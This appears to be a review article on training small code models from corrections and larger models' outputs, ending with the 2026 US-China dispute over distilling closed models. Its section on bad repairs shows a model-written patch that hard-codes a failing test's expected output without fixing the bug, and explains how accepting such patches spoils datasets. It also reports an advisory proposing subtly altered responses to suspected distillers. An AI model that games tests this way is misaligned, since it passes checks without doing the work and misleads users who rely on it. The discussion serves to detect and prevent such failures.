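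Chen and colleagues also compared their method with ILF, an earlier approach in which people wrote the corrections. On a set of MBPP problems, ChatGPT's corrections gave a pass@1 of 46.8%, compared with 36% for ILF. ChatGPT's corrections cost less than a dollar, while the human-written ones cost over $4,000. With ten attempts per problem, the two methods performed about equally well.

### Learning to explain and repair

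In *LeDex*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) built a larger set of repairs and added an explanation of each bug. They sampled 20 attempts per problem from StarCoder and CodeLlama models and collected about 40,800 wrong programs, which GPT-3.5 then explained and repaired. Its repairs passed the tests for 46% of the wrong programs on basic MBPP problems but only 26% on contest problems, leaving 13,735 records. Keeping only the repairs that pass therefore leaves relatively few examples of the hardest bugs.

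The student's training input included the wrong program, but the loss excluded that program's tokens, so the student didn't learn to write the mistake. The researchers repeated the process with repairs written by CodeLlama-34B and by the student itself, CodeLlama-7B. Each table cell shows the student's pass@1 on its first attempt and after one repair.

| Author of the repairs | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
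|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 27.4 → 31.8 | 37.2 → 43.0 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 33.3 → 40.2 | 41.8 → 46.3 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 33.1 → 41.1 | 41.6 → 48.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 30.8 → 46.6 | 43.0 → 51.6 |

The teacher's strength made little consistent difference to first attempts, and training on the student's own repairs gave the best first-attempt score on HumanEval+. The stronger teacher helped more on the second attempt, where GPT-3.5's repairs added 15.8 points on HumanEval+ and the student's own added 6.9. Some of this gap could come from the number of repairs available for training, since fewer of a weaker model's repairs pass the tests.

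The student received feedback from the benchmark's own tests on which attempts had failed and why, so the scores after repair are not ordinary pass@1 scores. A programmer asking for new code often has no such tests.

The explanations were more useful to people than to the student. Asking CodeLlama-7B to explain the bug before repairing it changed its score by about one point at most, sometimes downward. But developers rated StarCoder-15B's explanations 2.60 out of 5 after training, up from 1.73 before. They rated GPT-3.5's explanations 3.21. A wrong explanation can also lead the model to a wrong repair. *Debug like a Human* (2024) gives this as the reason StarCoder's self-written explanations and execution traces didn't improve its programs on HumanEval. The paper's own method gives the model values recorded while the program runs, so the model doesn't have to guess them.

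### A model that teaches itself from error messages

More recent methods can use the correction without writing out a repaired program. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both student and teacher. The student sees only the problem, while the teacher also sees what happened when the student's program ran.

A training step works as follows:

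1. The student writes several programs for a problem, and a sandbox runs them.
2. For each failed program, the developer builds a new prompt that contains the problem and the feedback, such as an error message with the input that caused it. If another attempt passed, the prompt contains that program too.
3. The same model, given this prompt, scores every token of the original program. It doesn't write a new one.
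4. Training moves the student's probabilities toward those scores.

If $x$ is the problem, $f$ the feedback and $y_t$ the token at position $t$, the credit for that token is

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

This is on-policy distillation with the informed model in place of a larger teacher. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to write a program that returned all the numbers from 1 to n, and it wrote `range(1, n + 1)`. When the feedback "Don't include n." was added to its prompt, the model assigned a lower probability to the part of the program that included n and left the probabilities of most other tokens largely unchanged, although it had not seen a corrected version.

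On 131 LiveCodeBench problems, self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%. Reinforcement learning from test results reached 41.2%, which self-distillation matched with a quarter as many generated programs. The model was trained and scored on the same 131 problems. Training feedback came from a random half of each problem's tests, and the final score used all of them. The comparison between training methods is fair, but these figures don't measure performance on new problems. The researchers note that the model beat Claude Sonnet 4's 40.5% on the public leaderboard, but this means little because the model had trained on the problems used to score it.

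They also tried ordinary training on repairs, in which the informed model wrote new programs and the student learned from the successful ones as demonstrations. This gave 42.7%, six points less than scoring the student's original programs, and required twice as much generation.

The type of feedback made a large difference:

| Added to the teacher's prompt | Teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
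|---|---|---|
| Test output | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| A passing program by the student | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, and the failed attempt | 39.3 | 44.5 |

The teacher did worse when it was shown the student's failed attempt. The program it then wrote produced the same test output as the student's 30% of the time, compared with 10% when it had not seen the attempt. A model that reads a wrong program before correcting it can end up repeating the same approach.

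Self-teaching also depends on how well the model uses feedback. It was slightly better than reinforcement learning for Qwen3-0.6B and worse for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Stability is another problem. When the teacher changed immediately with every update to the student, accuracy peaked at 36.1%, compared with 48.8% for a frozen teacher and about 50% for one that changed slowly.

Error messages, unlike a pass-or-fail reward, can help even when no attempt passes. On LiveCodeBench problems that the original model solved in fewer than 3% of batches of 64 attempts, training on the feedback for a single problem needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to reach a solution.

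### Learning to revise from a single verdict

Error messages aren't available for every task. *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tells the model only whether its attempt was right or wrong.

In their first phase, the model writes several attempts, then starts over after a wrong one or rephrases a correct one. The researchers keep about 6,000 successful revisions and train the model on two tasks. In the first, the model sees the attempt and whether it was correct, and writes the revision. In the second, it sees only the problem and learns to write the attempt, the words announcing a fresh start, and the revision. Unlike LeDex, the second task trains the model to write wrong attempts, provided it then corrects them.

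The second phase shortens the model's answers. A frozen copy of the model receives each new attempt with its verdict and scores the tokens, and the student learns from these scores. The researchers measured answer length in maths, where the first phase raised the average from 3,708 tokens to 8,458 and the second reduced it to 3,518.

The researchers trained two models on 15,000 Codeforces problems in C++ and Python. Each cell shows the LiveCodeBench score, followed by the score on 500 Codeforces problems kept out of training.

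| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 / 48.0 | 32.4 / 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 57.2 / 49.1 | 41.0 / 31.7 |
| Own correct solutions | 68.0 / 50.9 | 49.4 / 39.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 62.6 / 52.2 | 43.6 / 37.1 |
| Own revisions (first phase) | 74.4 / 52.7 | 59.6 / 42.8 |
| Both phases | 82.6 / 56.1 | 57.8 / 43.5 |

Revisions beat the model's own correct solutions in all four comparisons, and they also beat solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. But the size of the gain is uncertain. Qwen3-4B improved by 20.8 points on LiveCodeBench and by 8.1 on Codeforces, although the Codeforces problems came from the same source as its training data. Reinforcement learning was also limited to four attempts at each question in a single pass, and He and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might help it.

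The first phase was necessary. Without it, the second phase raised Qwen3-4B's average over all the maths and code benchmarks from 49.8 to only 51.4, compared with 60.3 for the full method. Before training, the model corrected a net 2.7% of its wrong answers on a maths benchmark when told they were wrong, so it could provide little useful training signal. After the first phase, it corrected 15%. Hübotter and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model needed no such preparation, probably because an error message contains much more information than a statement that an answer is right or wrong.

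### When the teacher follows the student's mistake

In on-policy distillation with a separate teacher, a student's mistake may lead the teacher to continue it. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (October 2026) measures how often this happens in maths.

The student was Qwen3-1.7B, and the teacher was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers took 85 wrong student solutions to problems that the teacher could usually solve, cut each one off at several points, and had the teacher finish it. The teacher reached the right answer 82% of the time when it started without any of the student's work. When it continued from near the end of a wrong solution, its success rate was 29%, and 35% of its continuations ended in the student's own wrong answer. When it continued correct student solutions, its success rate never fell below 93%, so length alone can't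 explain the decline.

The teacher could still recognize mistakes. When it listed errors in the unfinished solutions, another model judged 73% to 81% of them to be real, with no clear decline where the teacher was least able to recover. These percentages don't measure how many errors the teacher missed.

The proposed method, CriticOPD, uses this ability. The teacher compares the student's wrong solution with the reference answer and lists the errors. Given this critique, the student keeps its solution up to the last error and rewrites the rest. The teacher then scores the rewritten part, also given the critique, while the student learns to write that part without it.

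This raised the student's average on six maths benchmarks from 50.1 with plain on-policy distillation to 54.7. Giving the student the reference answer without the critique lowered the average to 48.7, perhaps because it learned to give answers without valid derivations. The critique-trained student also wrote answers almost twice as long, and it did worse than the student trained with plain distillation when answers were limited to 8,000 tokens.

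None of the training problems involved code. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the student scored 65.9% and 60.4%, slightly below the 66.3% and 61.9% it reached after plain distillation, so the method hasn't yet shown a benefit for programming. The underlying problem could well occur in code, for example when a student starts with an algorithm that is too slow and the teacher completes it neatly. It may be less severe for agents that run tests, because the test output shows the teacher that something is wrong.

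### When a correction carries more than a fresh solution

Corrections don't always beat fresh solutions. As a comparison in CriticOPD, the teacher rewrote the student's maths solutions to fix the errors. Students of two sizes averaged 41.4 and 22.1 when trained on these rewrites, and 42.0 and 23.2 when trained with the same loss on the teacher's fresh solutions. Nobody had checked either set for correctness, whereas Chen and colleagues kept only repairs that passed tests.

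In He and colleagues' experiments with Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, checking the training solutions for correctness made a large difference. Qwen2.5-7B solved 41.0% of the puzzles before training, 55.2% after training on its own correct first attempts, and 63.0% after training on its own correct revisions. When the revisions were not checked, it solved only 52.9%. Training on GPT-4o's checked solutions gave 61.7%, about the same as training on the model's own checked revisions.

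A correction therefore seems most valuable when the student's approach is sound, the student makes that mistake regularly, and tests have confirmed the repair. If the approach is wrong, a fresh solution is probably better. For example, a repairer might fix an indexing error in a program that looks for duplicates by comparing every pair, but leave the slow method in place.

### How a bad repair becomes a new error

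A repairer that sees the failing test can satisfy it without fixing the program. For `common`, such an overfitted patch might look like this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    if shared == [1, 6, 8]:
        return shared
    return list(set(shared))
```

The program now passes the test that exposed the bug but still fails on most other lists that the original got wrong. Used as a demonstration, the program teaches the student to add a pointless special case. In a preference pair, the special case is the only difference between the two programs, so it is all that DPO rewards. Skill training could do the most damage, because the prompt contains the expected output and the student can learn to copy it into the program.

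Many repairs fail, so accepting even a small share of the bad ones can spoil a dataset. If a teacher correctly repairs 30 of 100 programs and the tests accept 10% of the bad repairs, 81% of the accepted repairs are correct. If seeing the tests helps the teacher get 30% of its bad repairs accepted, the share of accepted repairs that are correct falls to 59%.

Both Chen and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues took this risk, since they showed the teacher test failures and then used the same tests to accept its repairs. In personalised distillation, the tests could also be wrong. ChatGPT wrote only the inputs, and the expected outputs came from running ChatGPT's own solution. If that solution was the faulty `common`, the expected output would be [8, 1, 6]. A student's correct program would then fail, and ChatGPT's "repair" would pass only if it restored the bug.

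A developer can catch overfitted patches by withholding some tests from the repairer and accepting only repairs that also pass those tests. The expected outputs for the withheld tests need to come from a source other than the teacher's own solution, or code that repeats the teacher's mistakes will pass.

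## Evidence from released models and from the dispute over closed-model outputs

A company's report on a released model shows what its training methods achieve together, with far more data and computing power than most researchers have. Unlike an experiment, the report can't isolate a cause, because the company has usually changed many things at once.

### Small models trained on a larger one's solutions

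The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning six Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. These students were trained only on demonstrations. On LiveCodeBench, the 7-billion-parameter student solved 37.6% of the problems and the 32-billion-parameter student solved 57.2%, compared with 65.9% for R1. The same 32-billion-parameter base model reached 40.2% when the developers trained it with reinforcement learning and no demonstrations.

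*ConvCodeWorld* (2025), an independent test, found less benefit. It tests whether models can correct their programs over several turns of conversation, using error messages and comments at novice or expert level. R1's Llama-70B and Qwen-32B students showed no significant improvement over other models. On a score that gives more credit for solving a problem in fewer turns, the Llama student did worse than the Llama model it was made from, and it made poorer use of expert comments. R1's solutions show a model working alone, so they probably gave the students little practice in using feedback.

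Alibaba routinely distils its small models. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the process for six models, five with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. Each student first learned from teachers' written answers, both with and without long reasoning. It then wrote its own answers, and training moved its token probabilities toward those of Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Alibaba had access to these probabilities because it owns the teachers.

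Several of the experiments on self-generated data started from the finished versions of Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from much larger teachers. These experiments show that a distilled model can improve further without a teacher, but not that it could have reached its starting point without one.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 improved a great deal when trained on code data from a larger model. The 405-billion-parameter version, which had no stronger Llama 3 model to learn from, didn't improve when trained on its own code data, and sometimes got worse. Its own data became useful after Meta added execution feedback, which involved checking each program for errors, running it against tests the model had written, and having the model revise the programs that failed.

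### Passing the teacher on contest problems

The clearest report of a student overtaking its teacher on code is Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Nvidia trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on 2.8 million answers to coding problems, about half generated by the original DeepSeek-R1 and the rest by an updated version, DeepSeek-R1-0528. It then trained the model further in five stages of reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after each stage.

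| Stage | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 63.1 | 34.5 |
| Rewards from a model of human preferences | 72.3 | 38.8 |
| Rewards for following instructions | 72.7 | 38.4 |
| Rewards for maths answers | 72.4 | 39.7 |
| Rewards for passing coding tests | 74.8 | 39.6 |
| Rewards for software repairs (final model) | 74.6 | 43.1 |
| Teacher (DeepSeek-R1-0528) | 73.3 | 57.6 |

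After training on demonstrations, the student was ten points behind its teacher on LiveCodeBench. By the end of training, it was 1.3 points ahead, or about six problems out of 454. That small lead is weak evidence on its own, but the student also led on LiveCodeBench Pro, which uses harder contest problems. On problems from April to July 2025, it solved 68.9% of the easy ones and 10.5% of the medium ones, compared with 63.9% and 7.0% for the teacher.

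The preference stage added 9.2 of the 11.5 points, even though its prompts included no maths or programming. The developers had trained a separate 72-billion-parameter reward model on 82,000 preference pairs, so the method was preference-based but not reward-free. They credit the improvement to shorter and less repetitive reasoning. Training cut answers off at 12,000 tokens, and unfinished answers earned low rewards, so the student learned to finish its answers. A model that runs out of space before it writes a program fails the problem even if it could have solved it. Much of the gain may therefore come from ability that the student had already learned from the demonstrations.

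The developers also used the teacher, DeepSeek-R1-0528, to filter problems for the coding stage, removing every problem it failed in all eight attempts. This left problems the teacher could solve at least occasionally, and the student could surpass the teacher by solving them more often. This fits the theory of selection by tests.

On SWE-bench Verified, which requires repairs to real software projects, the student stayed more than 14 points behind. The reward may be one reason. For contest problems, a program earned a reward only if it passed every test. For software repairs, the developers ran no tests and instead rewarded the student when another model judged its change similar in meaning to a human programmer's. A correct repair that used a different approach could therefore earn little reward. The longer inputs may also have been hard for a 14-billion-parameter model.

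In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Nvidia's next model, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. For code, it learned mainly from a different teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI lets anyone download. The training set held 4.2 million answers to contest problems. When a problem had tests, the developers kept only answers whose code passed them; otherwise, they generally preferred answers with longer reasoning. The Codeforces column gives a rating like those used in chess.

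| Model | LiveCodeBench v6 | LiveCodeBench Pro, easy | LiveCodeBench Pro, medium | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (teacher) | 87.0 | 88.5 | 31.1 | 2320 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 27.6 | 2320 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2, able to run Python | 88.4 | 89.3 | 36.8 | 2345 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, same base model | 68.3 | 54.5 | 3.5 | 1681 |

The student matched its teacher overall but fell slightly behind on the medium problems. It beat the teacher on all four measures only when it could run code, which isn't an equal comparison. The last row shows how much the later training matters, since Nemotron-3-Nano started from the same base model and finished 19 points lower on LiveCodeBench.

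GPT-OSS-120B was among the worst teachers for small students in the maths comparison of 11 teachers described earlier. Each student learned from 5,000 problems, without reinforcement learning. Nvidia's success suggests that a teacher's poor results in a small trial may not predict its results on millions of examples with tests.

For reinforcement learning on code, Yang and colleagues removed the problems that the teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, solved in all eight attempts, which left just 3,500. The teacher had failed at least once on each of these, so the tests could add information that it lacked. They also used on-policy distillation, with earlier versions of the student as teachers, to recover abilities that later training stages had weakened.

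### Limits of developers' reports

Scores for every stage can't measure each stage's separate value, because a stage's gain depends on which stages came before it. If Nvidia had put the coding stage first, that stage might have taught the model to finish its answers, and the preference stage's gain would then have been attributed to the coding stage.

A single stage can also combine several changes. In one step of R1's own training, DeepSeek added a large amount of general text and software engineering data. R1's LiveCodeBench score rose only from 63.5 to 64.6, while its score on Aider-Polyglot, which tests code editing in several programming languages, rose from 25.6 to 44.8. The software engineering data probably caused most of the second gain, but the published scores aren't enough to confirm this.

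Some reports do include a comparison that changes only one thing. Yang and colleagues trained one model on records of agents working in software projects, and another on those records plus simpler tasks such as finding the faulty file. The second model scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, with 49.9% against 48.9% for one attempt and 65.2% against 62.8% for four. The cause of this small gain is easier to identify than the cause of the 19-point difference between Nvidia's two finished models.

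The history of the base model is usually harder to trace. Nvidia published the data it used for later training of both Nemotron-Cascade models, but the first was built on a base model whose training text Alibaba hasn't released. DeepSeek says it trained R1's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It also found that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the base model could have gained some of those models' knowledge from them. A developer can therefore train on a closed model's outputs without sending that model a request.

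Leaked test problems are another difficulty. Wang and colleagues removed training examples that shared nine consecutive words or symbols with a test problem, and they tested only on problems published after August 2024, when their training data ended. But Alibaba released the Qwen3 base model in 2025, so its training data could include some of these problems, and the teacher's could too. The student's lead on problems from mid-2025 is stronger evidence, since most of those came out after both models.

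Comparisons between companies add another source of error. Nvidia used other developers' published scores when they existed, and those developers may have allowed their models more or less reasoning than Nvidia did. By Nvidia's figures, Alibaba's finished Qwen3-14B scored 63.5 on LiveCodeBench v6, almost the same as Nvidia's student after training on demonstrations from R1. Both models began as Qwen3-14B-Base, but the scores may not be comparable enough to show that two such different kinds of distillation produced similar results.

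### Does imitation copy only style?

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) challenged the belief, held by many developers at the time, that small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers had nearly caught up with it. The researchers trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of such answers. Human raters judged the results competitive with ChatGPT, but on tests of knowledge and programming the models had closed little or none of the gap, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure without becoming equally reliable. The paper concluded that open developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation.

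Later models contradict the strong version of this argument, that text from a teacher can't transfer much ability. LiveCodeBench runs the code, so a confident tone doesn't raise the score, and R1's 32-billion-parameter student scored 17 points higher on it than the same base model trained with reinforcement learning alone. Compared with the students of 2023, the newer ones had better base models, teachers that wrote out long reasoning, and far more examples of the skill that the tests measured.

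Their success also came mostly where the data were concentrated, as the 2023 researchers would have predicted. Nvidia's 14-billion-parameter student beat its teacher on contest problems but scored 69.6% on a graduate-level science test, against the teacher's 81.0%. Nemotron-Cascade 2 led Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3.5-35B-A3B by 12.6 points on LiveCodeBench v6, but scored 21.1% to the Qwen model's 40.5% on Terminal-Bench, where an agent works through a computer's command line. Yang and colleagues say they need stronger pretraining for knowledge and more reinforcement learning for agents, neither of which is a call for more teacher-generated text.

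The sceptics also have a point about how much ability transfers. After training on demonstrations alone, R1's best-known student was about nine points behind R1 on LiveCodeBench, and Nvidia's was ten points behind its teacher. Nvidia's student caught up only after reinforcement learning. Both students gained a lot of ability from their teachers' text, but on this evidence the text alone wasn't enough for them to match their teachers.

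### Why developers want substitutes for closed models

The first obstacle is contractual. According to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without its permission. Reuters also notes that distillation isn't illegal. A developer who breaks the terms risks losing their account or being sued, and it isn't clear whether a free 7-billion-parameter code model counts as a competitor.

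Many owners of closed models also withhold token probabilities and show only a summary of a reasoning model's working. R1's students learned from complete reasoning, and a student trained on summaries would miss the checks and changes of approach that seem to account for much of the benefit.

Nvidia used DeepSeek-R1-0528 to generate 1.39 million coding answers, each up to about 32,000 tokens long. If the average answer had 10,000 tokens and a closed model charged $10 per million tokens, a dataset of that size would cost about $139,000. A developer would pay again for every new version. The closed model's owner can also retire the model or close the developer's account, and the developer then can't extend the dataset or repeat the work.

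Nvidia avoided these problems by using teachers with downloadable weights, from DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI. Its results are the best evidence here that a strong small code model doesn't need a closed teacher. However, an open teacher may have learned from a closed one. Using the open teacher frees the developer from the closed model's terms, but it doesn't settle where the knowledge came from, which is the central question in a dispute between the United States and China.

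### What the documents show about distillation in China

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. Some of the papers openly describe using OpenAI's models to produce training data. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. A February 2026 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan deals more directly with code. It describes having GPT-4o write plans for teams of agents working on programming problems, then using those plans to train a smaller model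 to organize such work.

These papers show that Chinese companies and universities have trained models on the outputs of American models. But the datasets whose sizes Reuters gives are small, and a published experiment may be unrelated to a company's main product. The government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for industry, but according to AsiaOne they don't instruct companies to distil American models.

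*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models. Both Nvidia models depended on answers from DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek published its models for others to use, whereas the owners of closed models restrict such use of theirs.

### What American companies and agencies allege

The accusations concern secret collection on a much larger scale. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had tried to copy their models in this way. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Chinese laboratories and its Claude models, made through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google described one campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and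 Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax among those responsible.

Those volumes would be enough to improve a student model. Nvidia's first student learned to code from 2.8 million answers, and students in the experiments described earlier improved substantially with fewer than 100,000. But an exchange may be only one step of a longer task, and the count doesn't show which answers entered a training set or what they contributed.

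In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object that the companies used it to take restricted capabilities, in breach of the terms of use, and made it the core of their development. The companies allegedly accessed the models through resellers that hid their identity and through premium subscriptions shared among many developers.

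Several of the accusations concern code. The agencies say that Alibaba used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve Qwen's software engineering, and that MiniMax drew on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its M2 model. They also say that Moonshot trained Kimi-K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

The case against DeepSeek lists models, skills and periods, but includes no account records or samples of training data that an outsider could check. Some details are also puzzling. The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after the original R1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed in late September. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but their list doesn't distinguish between versions. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b,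 which OpenAI distributes for free. None of this shows that the central accusation is false, and the agencies may hold evidence that they can't publish.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory, and a spokesperson called the allegations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry said distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Its response doesn't address the fraudulent accounts and instead defends distillation itself, which the agencies hadn't called wrong. In talks in July, according to an American official quoted by Reuters, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property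 theft, but they made no firm commitments.

The advisory recommends that American companies subtly alter their models' responses to suspected distillers, which could also affect developers who have done nothing wrong. If a company wrongly suspected a small laboratory, that laboratory would receive flawed training data without knowing it. The planted-error experiments suggest that a consistent alteration would be especially harmful.

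### How much of the gap distillation explains

The best open models are now only months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). The research group Epoch AI estimated the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). These estimates do not explain the size of the gap.

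An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an interest in its answer, since crediting distillation strengthens the case for tighter controls and crediting the other factors reflects better on Chinese developers.

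In an April 2026 memorandum, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, wrote that distilled models don't reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios reports that he also argued the distilled models' abilities may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting distillation. The Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers warned that relying heavily on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

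R1's development shows how hard it is to separate the effect of teacher-generated data from that of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, from the base model by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. It scored 50.0 on LiveCodeBench, and the finished R1 scored 65.9. If Guo and colleagues' account is complete, most of R1's score didn't require a teacher's solutions during this training. But the base model had already been trained on web pages containing many answers from OpenAI's models, and nobody outside DeepSeek can tell how much those pages contributed. To measure the effect, a company would have to train the same base model with and without the American models' text.
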